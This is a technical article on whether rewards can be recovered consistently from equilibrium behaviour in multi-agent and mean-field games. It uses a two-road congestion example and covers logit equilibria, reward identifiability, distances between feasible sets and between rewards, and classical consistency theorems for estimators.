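# Consistency of Reward Recovery from Equilibrium Demonstrations

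## Games, equilibria and the task of inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward, the numerical score it tries to maximize, from its behavior. An observer sees the agent's situations and choices and looks for a reward that would explain the choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first studied the problem in 2000, for a single agent, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

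The problem changes with several agents, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. Drivers avoid crowded roads, and firms consider their rivals when setting prices. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists pricing algorithms, network defence and freight routing among the settings where an observer can record competitors' moves but not the payoffs behind them. Game theorists describe settled behaviour in such settings as an equilibrium, and the observer's data are samples from it. A method for inferring the reward is consistent if its estimates converge to the true reward as the number of samples grows.

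### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses the Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting over time. At each step the environment is in some state s, which holds everything that matters for what happens next. Each of N agents picks an action, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. Agent i then receives a reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N), which depends on all the agents' actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. The state would hold the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, the actions are degrees of braking and acceleration, and the reward balances safety against speed.

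Agent i's policy πᵢ(a | s) gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Its return is the sum of its rewards over the whole game, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. If each agent acts only once and there is no state, the Markov game reduces to a normal-form game, the kind written as a payoff table in introductory game theory.

No policy is best for agent i in isolation, since its expected return Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) also depends on π₋ᵢ, the policies of everyone else. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

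Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

One game can have several such equilibria, with different payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hunters do well if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to hunt a hare does better by hunting a hare too, so both outcomes are equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this variation in payoffs the first fundamental difference from the single-agent problem, where all optimal policies have the same return.

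### Noisy equilibrium and temperature

Nash equilibrium is an awkward model to fit to data because it assumes that agents never take a suboptimal action. A single careless move therefore has probability zero under any reward that makes the move a mistake, yet real agents do make such moves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, give the example of a restaurant customer in a hurry who orders an acceptable dish instead of their favourite.

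The usual remedy is a noisy equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the idea under the name quantal response equilibrium. Its most common version uses the logit formula

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(a) is the expected return from action a given how the others behave, and τ > 0 is the temperature, the parameter that sets how noisy the choices are. The formula describes an equilibrium because Q(a) depends on the other agents' choice probabilities, which must satisfy the same formula. All the probabilities have to fit together at once.

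As τ grows, choices become closer to uniformly random over the available actions. As τ falls to zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit equilibria then approach Nash equilibria, though not necessarily every Nash equilibrium of the game. A prisoner's dilemma from *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) illustrates the size of the effect. Each player receives 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 12 and the other player receives 0. Defection is always the better choice, so neither player cooperates in the Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium, each player cooperates about one time in six at τ = 2.5 and almost never at τ = 0.25.

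There are two ways to derive the logit formula. Economists suppose that each agent perceives every payoff with an independent random error and picks the action that looks best. If the errors follow an extreme value distribution, this produces exactly the logit probabilities. Machine learning researchers suppose that each agent maximises its return plus τ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. This is why the equilibrium is also commonly called an entropy-regularised equilibrium. In games with many steps, Q(a) also includes later rewards and later entropy terms.

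Goeree and colleagues write the formula with a precision λ = 1/τ, which Liao and colleagues write as η. Only the ratio of reward to temperature enters the formula, so doubling both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 and absorb it into the scale of the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) instead infers the temperature along with the payoffs.

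### Mean-field games

A Markov game with thousands of agents is intractable to analyse directly because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. A mean-field game avoids this problem by assuming that the agents are identical and that each reacts only to the distribution of the whole population. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin et al., 2022) traces the model to work by Lasry and Lions and by Huang, Caines and Malhamé in 2006 and 2007, and illustrates it with a moving crowd. Each pedestrian wants to reach a target with little effort and is slowed by dense areas, so they respond to how many people are in the way, regardless of who those people are.

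The population distribution μₜ(s) is the share of agents in state s at time t, in the limit of infinitely many agents. The reward becomes r(s, a, μₜ), and transitions may depend on μₜ too. Everyone follows the same policy π. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, define a mean-field Nash equilibrium as a pair (μ, π) that meets two conditions:

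- **Best response.** Given μ, no other policy earns an agent a higher expected return than π.
- **Population condition.** If everyone follows π, the resulting population distribution is μ.

The population condition has an explicit form. Starting from a known μ₀, the shares evolve by

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ),

which simply adds up the agents arriving in s′ from every state and by every action. Papers call this condition "population consistency"; it has nothing to do with the consistency of an estimator.

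In the best-response condition, μ stays fixed while the agent considers alternatives, because one agent among infinitely many cannot change it. In a finite population, an agent does change μ slightly, so the mean-field solution is only approximately a Nash equilibrium there. Laurière and colleagues note that the possible gain from deviating goes to zero as the population grows.

A noisy mean-field equilibrium keeps the population condition and replaces the best response with the noisy one. Chen and colleagues (2021) cite the consequence that any given μ has exactly one noisy best response, whereas several policies can tie for best in the Nash version. The equilibrium itself is guaranteed to be unique only when the temperature is high enough relative to the rewards.

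### The inverse problem

All these models take a reward and produce an equilibrium, while the observer has to infer the reward from the equilibrium. Suppose the reward belongs to a known family with parameter ω, a list of numbers such as the weights an agent puts on travel time and crowding. The agents are playing an equilibrium produced by the true parameter ω∗. The observer has to recover ω∗ from M independent demonstrations of that equilibrium, each a recorded trajectory of states and actions. A demonstration covers all the agents in a game with a few agents, but only one agent in a mean-field game. The observer cannot question the agents or ask for further data. If ω∗ allows several equilibria, the usual set-up assumes that all M demonstrations come from the same one.

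Imitation learning copies the policy from the data, which is enough for an observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour. But a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, as Arora and Doshi point out, while the reward usually still applies and lets the observer compute what the agents will do next. The observer can also learn the agents' goals from their rewards. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this first among the reasons for inferring rewards, especially for an observer who must compete or cooperate with the agents.

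### Two roads

A small example contains most of the difficulties. A large population of drivers chooses once between roads A and B. If a share p of them takes A, a driver on A receives b − cp and a driver on B receives −c(1 − p). The number b is the built-in appeal of road A, perhaps because it is shorter, and c > 0 is the cost of congestion, the same on both roads. The reward parameter is the pair ω = (b, c). A's advantage over B is

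(b − cp) + c(1 − p) = b − c(2p − 1),

which shrinks as A fills up.

This is a mean-field game with one step and no state, so the population distribution reduces to the share p. The population condition requires p to equal the probability that each driver picks A. A demonstration is one driver's choice.

A Nash equilibrium with drivers on both roads is called an interior equilibrium. The advantage must then be zero, because otherwise drivers on the worse road would switch. Transport researchers know this as Wardrop's first principle, which says that all routes in use take the same time and no unused route is faster. Solving b − c(2p − 1) = 0 gives p = 1/2 + b/(2c), which lies strictly between 0 and 1 when |b| < c. When b exceeds c, everyone takes A.

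At equilibrium, drivers can have a lower average reward than they could achieve by coordinating. The average reward is highest at p = 1/2 + b/(4c), so with b = 0.4c the drivers would be best off with 60% on road A, but the equilibrium puts 70% there. An observer who assumes that the equilibrium split maximizes the average reward will infer the wrong reward. In the 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues found this error in an earlier method that treated the population as a single decision-maker.

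In a noisy equilibrium with temperature 1, the logit formula makes the log-odds of choosing A equal to A's advantage:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b − c(2p − 1).

As p increases from 0 to 1, the left side rises from minus infinity to plus infinity while the right side falls, so each pair (b, c) produces exactly one share. *New Formulations of the Stochastic User Equilibrium with Logit Route Choice* offers another way to read the equation. If we add the temperature times the logarithm of the probability of choosing a road to that road's cost, Wardrop's principle holds again for the adjusted costs. With b = 1.25 and c = 1, about 70% of drivers take A at temperature 1, but all of them do at temperature zero.

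Suppose the observed share is p = 0.7. If the drivers are in a Nash equilibrium, then b = 0.4c. If they are in a noisy equilibrium with temperature 1, then b − 0.4c = log(7/3), or about 0.85. To predict how many drivers would leave road A after a new toll, a city needs the values of b and c, which cannot be determined from the share alone.

Liao and colleagues estimate the equilibrium from the observed actions, then solve the equilibrium equations for the reward. Whether more demonstrations will help depends on both steps. In the two-road example, the first step works if the fraction of recorded drivers on A converges to the true p. The second step works only if the equilibrium determines the reward, but p is one number and the reward has two, so p alone cannot determine both.

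## What it means for an inferred reward to be consistent

More demonstrations can determine the share of drivers on road A without determining b and c, so a claim of consistency has to include what the estimate converges to and in what sense.

### Convergence in probability and almost surely

Write ω̂_M for the estimate from M demonstrations. It converges in probability to ω∗ if, for every tolerance ε > 0,

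P(|ω̂_M − ω∗| > ε) → 0 as M → ∞.

The estimator converges almost surely if the sequence ω̂₁, ω̂₂, … tends to ω∗ with probability one. This is stronger than convergence in probability. For example, an estimator that, independently at each M, is off by one with probability 1/M and exactly right otherwise converges in probability. It does not converge almost surely, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and so, with probability one, the errors keep recurring.

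Newey and McFadden, in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (1994), define an estimator as consistent if it converges in probability to the true value, for every possible true value. Without the requirement to cover every value, an estimator that ignored the data and always returned b = 1 would be consistent whenever b was 1. They call consistency a mild property, since it only requires the estimate to be close to the truth when the sample is almost infinitely large.

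Consistency differs from unbiasedness, which means that the estimate is right on average at a fixed M. The first recorded driver's choice, coded 1 for road A and 0 for road B, is an unbiased estimate of p, but it never improves with more data. Now suppose the city knows c and the temperature is 1. The plug-in estimate b̂ = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) + c(2p̂ − 1), where p̂ is the fraction of recorded drivers on A, is consistent for b, but it has no finite average at any M because all M drivers might have taken the same road, which makes b̂ infinite. With ten drivers and p = 0.7, the chance that all ten took A is about 3%.

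An estimator's rate of convergence is how quickly its error shrinks as the data grow. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/M), which at p = 0.7 is 0.046 for 100 drivers and 0.0046 for 10,000. An estimator whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M is called root-M consistent. Liao and colleagues prove such a rate for two-player zero-sum games in which the noisy equilibrium determines the payoffs. If the players have m and n actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the estimated payoff matrix is at most a constant times (m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ))/M. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound on the error. A rate that tends to zero implies consistency, but a consistent estimator may converge too slowly to be useful.

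Convergence of the optimisation algorithm is also different, because it concerns the number of computing steps on a fixed data set. A flat training curve shows that the algorithm has stopped improving, perhaps at a local maximum. Newey and McFadden warn that consistency results for maximisers cover only the global maximum, and they suggest running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the best result. The algorithm need not find the maximum exactly, because their proof still holds if the objective at the estimate falls short of its maximum by an amount that tends to zero.

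### Behaviour, feasible set and reward

An observer may want to recover the behaviour, meaning the agents' policies and the population distribution. A more ambitious target is the feasible set, which contains every allowed reward under which that behaviour is an equilibrium. The most ambitious target is the true reward ω∗.

An estimator can be consistent for the behaviour and still give the wrong reward. Suppose the true values in the two-road example are b = 2.85 and c = 5, with temperature 1, so that 70% of drivers take road A. An observer who does not know c sets it to 1 and chooses b to match the observed share. As M grows, the fitted share converges to 70%, but the estimate of b converges to 1.25. The observer cannot detect this error with any amount of data from this equilibrium.

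The mistake becomes visible when the city adds a toll to road A that lowers the reward for taking it by one unit. The estimated reward predicts that the share of drivers on A will fall to 54%. Under the true reward it falls only to 63%, because drivers who leave A add to the congestion on B, and drivers care more about congestion than the estimated reward implies.

For this reason, An and Du (2026) score the recovered payoffs separately from the fit to behaviour when evaluating *DIML*, their method for inferring payoff rules from the actions of learning agents. One measure compares differences between payoffs, and another tests whether the inferred rule still predicts the agents' actions after their learning parameters are changed. A version of the method that assumed the wrong learning parameters did badly on the second measure in every experiment.

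Estimating the feasible set avoids having to choose between rewards that explain the data equally well. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) takes this approach for a single agent and leaves choosing one reward until later. Freihaut and Ramponi extend the definition to Markov games, where the set contains the rewards that make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium. In the two-road example with temperature 1, the feasible set is the part of the line b − 0.4c = log(7/3) where c > 0, which includes both the true reward and the wrong estimate.

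### Distance between sets

Convergence to a set requires a distance between sets. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance, which for sets X and Y and an ordinary distance d between points is

H(X, Y) = max{ sup_{x∈X} inf_{y∈Y} d(x, y), sup_{y∈Y} inf_{x∈X} d(x, y) }.

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the other set. Both directions are needed because measuring only from the estimated set to the true set would count an estimate containing a single feasible reward as perfect, and measuring only from the true set to the estimated set would do the same for the set of all possible rewards. As *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) notes, the distance between closed feasible sets is zero exactly when the sets coincide.

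In the Nash version of the two-road example, a true share of 0.7 gives the feasible line b = 0.4c, and an estimate of 0.71 gives b = 0.42c. If c can be at most 10, the Hausdorff distance between the lines is 0.2. If c has no upper limit, the distance is infinite however close the estimate is to 0.7, because the lines keep diverging. Theorems about feasible sets therefore put bounds on the rewards. For example, Metelli and colleagues keep every reward between −1 and 1, and Liao and colleagues cap the length of the parameter vector.

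Liao and colleagues construct a set that converges in this sense even when many payoffs fit the equilibrium. They substitute observed action frequencies into the equilibrium equations and keep every parameter that satisfies the equations up to a small error, since sampling noise can leave them with no exact solution. They shrink the tolerated squared error in proportion to 1/M, and the Hausdorff distance between their set and the true feasible set then shrinks like 1/√M.

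Good estimates of the behaviour do not always give good estimates of the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues prove that good estimates of the behaviour are enough for a single optimal agent when the only restriction on rewards is the bound. In that case the set depends on which actions the agent takes, not how often it takes them, because an optimal agent mixes only between equally good actions. In a game the frequencies also matter because they affect the other agents' payoffs. In the two-road example, for instance, the share p sets the slope of the feasible line.

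The guarantee can fail when the observer restricts the rewards further. In one example from Metelli and colleagues, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent's action leads to one of two states. The chosen action reaches the first state with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and the alternative reaches it with probability 1/2, so the first state must be worth at least as much as the second. An observer who estimates the chosen action's probability as 1/2 − ε/4 concludes the opposite, and the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart however small ε is. More data eventually corrects the error for any fixed ε > 0. If the true probability is exactly 1/2, every state-only reward is feasible, but an estimate slightly above or below 1/2 excludes half of them, so the estimated set does not converge.

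### Distance between equivalent rewards

Rewards that differ numerically can describe the same goals, and many do, so the distance between two rewards can be a poor measure of how much their goals differ. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that R and 100R rank all of a single agent's policies identically but may be far apart, while 0.01R and −0.01R are close together but rank the policies in opposite orders.

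Potential shaping is another change that leaves an agent's goals intact. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for the one at the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. A suitable distance should therefore be a pseudometric, which can be zero between different objects, and it should be zero between rewards that differ only by such changes.

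Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built the EPIC distance on this idea. It first replaces each reward R by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws from fixed distributions. Shaping changes the first term and the expectation by opposite amounts, so all shaped versions of R have the same C(R). EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The result lies between 0 and 1 and ignores positive rescaling, because correlation does. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the EPIC distance is small, a policy that is optimal for one reward loses little under the other, provided that the chosen distribution covers the transitions those policies produce.

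The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues also remove differences between rewards that average out over the next state. They divide each adjusted reward by its size and measure the distance between the results. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from using one reward in place of the other. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

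Both distances are defined for a single agent in a fixed environment, and Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work. In a game, each agent's environment includes the other agents' policies, which change with the rewards. Ignoring scale is also a problem in a noisy equilibrium with a known temperature. At temperature 1, b = 1.25 and c = 1 put 70% of drivers on road A, and doubling both numbers puts 79% there. An estimate that converges to the true reward only in EPIC distance could therefore predict the wrong behaviour. A common alternative is to choose one reward from each group of equivalent rewards, for example the one whose payoffs sum to zero over the agent's actions, and to measure the ordinary distance between the chosen rewards.

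### The standard consistency theorem

Most estimators of rewards maximise some objective Q̂_M(ω) computed from the data, such as the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations. As M grows, the objective approaches a limit Q₀(ω), the expected log-likelihood in this case. Abraham Wald proved the prototype consistency theorem for likelihood in 1949. Newey and McFadden give a general version, which says that ω̂_M converges in probability to ω∗ if

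1. Q₀ has a unique maximum, at ω∗;
2. the set Ω of allowed parameters is compact, which for a finite list of numbers means closed and bounded;
3. Q₀ is continuous;
4. Q̂_M converges to Q₀ uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between them over all of Ω tends to zero in probability.

For the proof, draw a small neighbourhood around ω∗. The rest of Ω is still compact and Q₀ is continuous, so Q₀ attains a highest value there, which must be lower than Q₀(ω∗) by some amount δ > 0. Once M is large, the gap between Q̂_M and Q₀ is very likely below δ/2 everywhere. Then

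Q₀(ω̂_M) > Q̂_M(ω̂_M) − δ/2 ≥ Q̂_M(ω∗) − δ/2 > Q₀(ω∗) − δ,

where the middle step holds because ω̂_M maximises Q̂_M. No point outside the neighbourhood has such a high value of Q₀, so ω̂_M must be inside it. If the uniform convergence is almost sure, so is the convergence of the estimate. Wellner (2001), in *Revision of Section 4.4*, proves Wald's theorem in this stronger form.

If the maximum is not unique, the same argument shows only that the estimate approaches the set of maximisers. In the two-road example with both b and c unknown, every point on the feasible line maximises the expected log-likelihood, so the estimate can end up anywhere on it. *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (Redner, 1981) extended Wald's results to cases where several parameters produce the same distribution of data.

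For likelihood, the maximum is unique whenever the reward is identified, meaning that no other allowed reward produces the same distribution of demonstrations. For other objectives, identification is necessary but may not be enough. Newey and McFadden observe that researchers often assume uniqueness when they cannot prove it, and advise them to check it in at least some special cases. The four-premise theorem uses identification to prove consistency but does not prove identification itself. When An and Du apply the theorem to payoffs inferred from play, they include uniqueness among their assumptions.

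Compactness stops the estimate from escaping to infinity. Let Q₀(ω) = −ω²/(1 + ω⁴), which has its only maximum at 0 but approaches the same value again as ω grows. Adding a narrow bump of height 1/M at ω = M gives Q̂_M. The bump's height goes to zero as M grows, so Q̂_M converges uniformly to Q₀, yet for every M > 1 the maximiser of Q̂_M lies close to M. Newey and McFadden show that compactness is unnecessary when the objective is concave, because a concave function cannot rise again far from its maximum.

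If Q₀ is not continuous, its values can approach the maximum near a second point without reaching it there. The gap δ in the proof is then zero, and a tiny sampling error can move the estimate near the wrong point. Continuity may fail in games with several equilibria, because a small change in the reward may move the agents from one equilibrium to another and make the likelihood jump.

The fourth premise requires more than convergence at each separate ω. Suppose the allowed parameters run from 0 to 1, Q₀(ω) = ω, and the true parameter is 1. Let Q̂_M equal Q₀ except for a spike of height 2 at 1/M, which narrows as M grows. At any fixed ω, the spike eventually moves past and Q̂_M(ω) converges to Q₀(ω), but the maximiser of Q̂_M is at 1/M, so it converges to 0 instead of 1. A flexible reward model can overfit in a similar way if, for every data set, some parameter fits the noise unusually well.

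Newey and McFadden give simple conditions that rule this out when the objective is an average over independent demonstrations. Besides compactness, each demonstration's contribution must be continuous in ω, and its absolute value must stay below a bound that doesn't depend on ω and has a finite average. Noisy equilibrium helps satisfy the bound. If rewards are bounded and the temperature is fixed, every available action has a probability above some positive minimum, so its log-likelihood is bounded. Under exact Nash play, the log-likelihood is minus infinity for any reward under which an observed action has zero probability.

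A simpler test applies when each demonstration has finitely many possible outcomes. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences' *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) gives a theorem by Rao that the maximum likelihood estimate, if it exists, is consistent when the parameter is a continuous function of the outcome probabilities. The two-road example meets this condition if c is known, because b = log(p/(1 − p)) + c(2p − 1) is continuous in p.

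### When only some root converges

Harald Cramér instead approached consistency through the derivative of the log-likelihood. This derivative is zero at an interior maximum, so an estimate there solves the likelihood equation, which sets the derivative to zero. He proved that, under smoothness conditions near ω∗, the equation has a solution, or root, that converges to ω∗, with probability tending to one. With one parameter, this is because the expected log-likelihood rises just to the left of ω∗ and falls just to the right. With enough data the sample log-likelihood does the same, so its derivative must cross zero in between.

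The argument does not cover the rest of the parameter set, where the equation may have other roots. Choosing the root nearest to ω∗ would require knowing ω∗. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences makes this objection, and adds that the maximum likelihood estimate need not be the root that converges. In *A Remark on the Roots of the Maximum Likelihood Equation*, Kraft and LeCam (1956) gave examples in which Cramér's conditions hold but the maximum likelihood estimate is not consistent. In *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of an Unknown Parameter*, Wald (1948) also proved that at least one root is consistent, for dependent observations, whereas his 1949 theorem is about the maximiser itself.

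The two-road example shows that a root of the likelihood equations can converge to the true reward ω∗ even when the data contain no information about which root it is. With both b and c unknown, every point on the line b − c(2p̂ − 1) = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) solves the equations. If the true c is 5, the root with c = 5 converges to ω∗ as M grows. Cramér's conditions exclude this case because they require the log-likelihood to curve downwards in every direction at the truth, and here it is flat along the line. Even where those conditions hold, the observer still has to find the right root.

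If the log-likelihood is strictly concave, the equation has at most one root, so any root the algorithm finds is the right one. If a cruder estimator is already known to be consistent, the observer can take the root closest to it. Otherwise the observer needs the global maximum and a proof that the maximiser converges.

Reward recovery methods usually fit rewards by gradient ascent, which stops where the derivative is close to zero. Some published theorems on games guarantee only that some root of the derivative converges to ω∗. The algorithm may stop at a different root, so these theorems don't guarantee that the reward it returns is close to the true one, even with unlimited data. That would require a proof that the true reward is the unique maximiser and that the algorithm reaches the maximum.

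## Estimating the population distribution from demonstrations

An agent's reward in a mean-field game depends on the population distribution μ, so an observer needs μ to score any candidate reward. The observer could solve the game for each candidate ω and use the resulting distribution, but would then have to compute a new equilibrium at every step of the fit. In both of their papers, Chen and colleagues instead estimate μ once from the demonstrations and hold it fixed while they fit the reward. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) makes the same substitution on the grounds that the number of demonstrations is sufficiently large.

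### Population shares from single agents

The estimate of μₜ(s) is the share of the M demonstrations that are in state s at time t:

μ̂ₜ(s) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1{sₜʲ = s},

where sₜʲ is the state at time t in demonstration j, and 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 100 recorded pedestrians are on a bridge at t = 5, the estimate for the bridge at that time is 0.3.

Each demonstration follows a single agent, whose probability of being in state s at time t equals the population share μₜ(s). This holds at time 0 because the agent's starting state is drawn at random from μ₀. Suppose it holds at time t. The agent follows the same policy and transitions as everyone else, so its probability of being in s′ at time t+1 is the same sum that gives μₜ₊₁(s′) in the population condition. The probabilities therefore match the shares at every time, and μ̂ₜ(s) is an unbiased estimate of μₜ(s).

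This argument relies on the recorded agents having initial states drawn at random from μ₀ and following the same policy as everyone else. If a city records only drivers from its northern suburbs, it will estimate the distribution of those drivers rather than of all drivers, however many it records.

The same demonstrations also give an estimate of the policy. The estimate of πₜ(a | s) is the fraction of agents in state s at time t who chose a, so it relies on only about Mμₜ(s) agents. With 1,000 demonstrations, the observer sees about ten choices in a state that holds 1% of the population, and none in a state that agents never visit. Iseri and Zhang (2021), in *Set Values for Mean Field Games*, exclude empty states by assuming that every transition has probability at least c > 0. Every state then holds at least a share c of the population at all times after the first.

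### How fast the shares converge

The average of independent draws from a distribution with a finite mean converges to that mean in probability by the weak law of large numbers, and almost surely by the strong law. Here the draws are the zeros and ones in the formula for μ̂ₜ(s), and their mean is μₜ(s). The probability that any one estimate fails to converge is zero, and there are finitely many states and time steps, so the probability that at least one estimate fails is also zero.

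For continuous states, such as positions on a map, the observer must compare whole distributions. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Well-posedness and propagation of chaos for multi-agent models with strategies* (2025) proves that the expected Wasserstein distance between the observed and true distributions tends to zero if the draws have a finite average distance from some fixed point.

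In their 2022 proof, Chen and colleagues write that μ̂ equals μ with probability one as M → ∞, but these laws imply only that μ̂ converges to μ. Exact equality becomes less likely as the data grow. If p = 0.7 in the two-road example, the chance that exactly 70 of 100 drivers take road A is about 9%, and the chance that exactly 7,000 of 10,000 do is below 1%. A proof that relies on μ̂ = μ must therefore also show that a small error in μ̂ has a small effect.

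The standard error, such as 0.046 for 100 drivers at p = 0.7, is only the typical size of the error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee at any finite M, without knowledge of p:

P(|μ̂ₜ(s) − μₜ(s)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Mε²).

To be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, the observer sets ε = 0.05 and the right side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05, which gives M = log(40)/0.005, or about 738 demonstrations. The normal approximation at p = 0.7 gives 323. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it holds for every value of p and does not rely on an approximation.

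The number of demonstrations needed grows slowly with the number of shares being estimated. Two of the numerical models in Chen and colleagues' experiments have ten states and 50 time steps, so about 500 shares each. The chance that at least one estimate misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the log(40) in the required number of demonstrations becomes log(20,000). About 1,981 demonstrations are then enough for all 500 estimates to be within 0.05 of the true shares with 95% confidence, less than three times as many as for one share.

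### From population shares to rewards

An error in μ̂ changes the reward the observer computes for each action. On road A the reward is b − cp, so an error of 0.05 in p shifts it by 0.05c, or 0.25 if c = 5. More generally, suppose the reward is Lipschitz in μ, meaning that it changes by at most a constant L times the change in μ. Then the reward error at each step is at most L times the error in μ̂ₜ, and these errors add up over a trajectory.

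Continuity is enough if only convergence is needed. By the continuous mapping theorem, if μ̂ converges to μ and a function g is continuous at μ, then g(μ̂) converges to g(μ) in the same sense.

One of Chen and colleagues' test games lacks this continuity. Firms have a product quality from 0 to 9 and decide at each step whether to invest in raising it. Investing brings the full improvement if the average quality in the market is below a threshold, but only half of it otherwise. If the true average is exactly at the threshold, the estimated average keeps falling on both sides of it however large M is, so the estimated transition probabilities do not converge. Otherwise, the estimate eventually stays on the same side of the threshold as the true average. For example, the firms start evenly spread over the ten levels, with an average of 4.5 and a threshold of 4. With 100 demonstrations, the estimated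 starting average falls below 4 about 4% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never does.

Best responses can also jump when the population estimate changes slightly. In the Nash version of the two-road example with b = 0.4c, drivers are indifferent between the roads at p = 0.7. If the observer estimates 0.71, road A looks worse by 0.02c, and the best response is for every driver to take B. A driver's highest achievable reward changes only slightly, so an objective that compares rewards is more stable than one that compares policies. Noisy equilibrium removes the jump. With b = 1.25, c = 1 and temperature 1, the response to an estimate of 0.71 puts 69.6% of drivers on A instead of 70%.

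The standard consistency theorem asks for more than convergence at each ω, because its fourth premise requires the whole objective to converge uniformly. If we write μ as a second argument of the objective, its error splits into two parts:

|Q̂_M(ω, μ̂) − Q₀(ω, μ)| ≤ |Q̂_M(ω, μ̂) − Q̂_M(ω, μ)| + |Q̂_M(ω, μ) − Q₀(ω, μ)|.

The last term is the ordinary sampling error with μ known, which Newey and McFadden's conditions control. The term before it is the effect of using μ̂ instead of μ, and it must vanish uniformly in ω. In the two-road example, the error c|p̂ − p| vanishes uniformly if c is at most 10, but if c is unbounded, some allowed c makes it arbitrarily large at any M. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough for the parameter set to be compact and each demonstration's contribution to the objective to be jointly continuous in ω and μ. A continuous function on a compact set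 is uniformly continuous, so a small error in μ has a small effect at every ω.

In their 2021 theorem, Chen and colleagues assume that the reward is differentiable in ω but not that it is continuous in μ. Their proof replaces μ̂ by its limit inside the derivative of the likelihood without showing that the convergence is uniform. Joint continuity and compactness would justify a uniform limit for the objective, and the same conditions on the derivative would justify a uniform limit for the derivative.

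### Agents recorded in the same play

This form of the law of large numbers requires independent demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues assume in both theorems. For their 2022 experiments, they run the equilibrium policy on 100 agents at once and count this single play of the game as 100 demonstrations. The earlier method, which treats the population as a single decision-maker, gets only one observation from each play. Chen and colleagues attribute their method's advantage in cooperative games to this difference.

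Whether the 100 demonstrations are independent depends on the game. In the finite version of a mean-field game, as *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) sets it up, players depend on one another only through the population distribution. If neither the transitions nor the policy responds to the actual distribution in that play, agents who start and act independently stay independent. This holds in a test game where each agent moves left or right as it chooses. In the investment game, however, a lucky run by some firms can push the average quality past the threshold and slow down all the others.

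Suppose any two of N agents have correlation ρ in whether they are in state s, and each is there with probability p. The variance of the observed share is

p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

With ρ = 0.05, 100 agents are as informative as 17 independent ones, and a million are less informative than 20 independent ones. The share converges as N grows only if ρ goes to zero.

Mathematicians call this fading of dependence chaos, a term from the study of large particle systems. A population is chaotic if the agents in any fixed-size group become independent, with a common distribution, as N grows. *On the Dynamics of Large Particle Systems in the Mean Field Limit* (2013) proves that this is equivalent to a law of large numbers across agents, in which population averages converge in probability to their expected values. According to *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos*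 (2025), it is enough to check pairs of agents. This fits the variance formula, which includes only the correlation between two agents. Propagation of chaos means that a population that starts out chaotic remains so.

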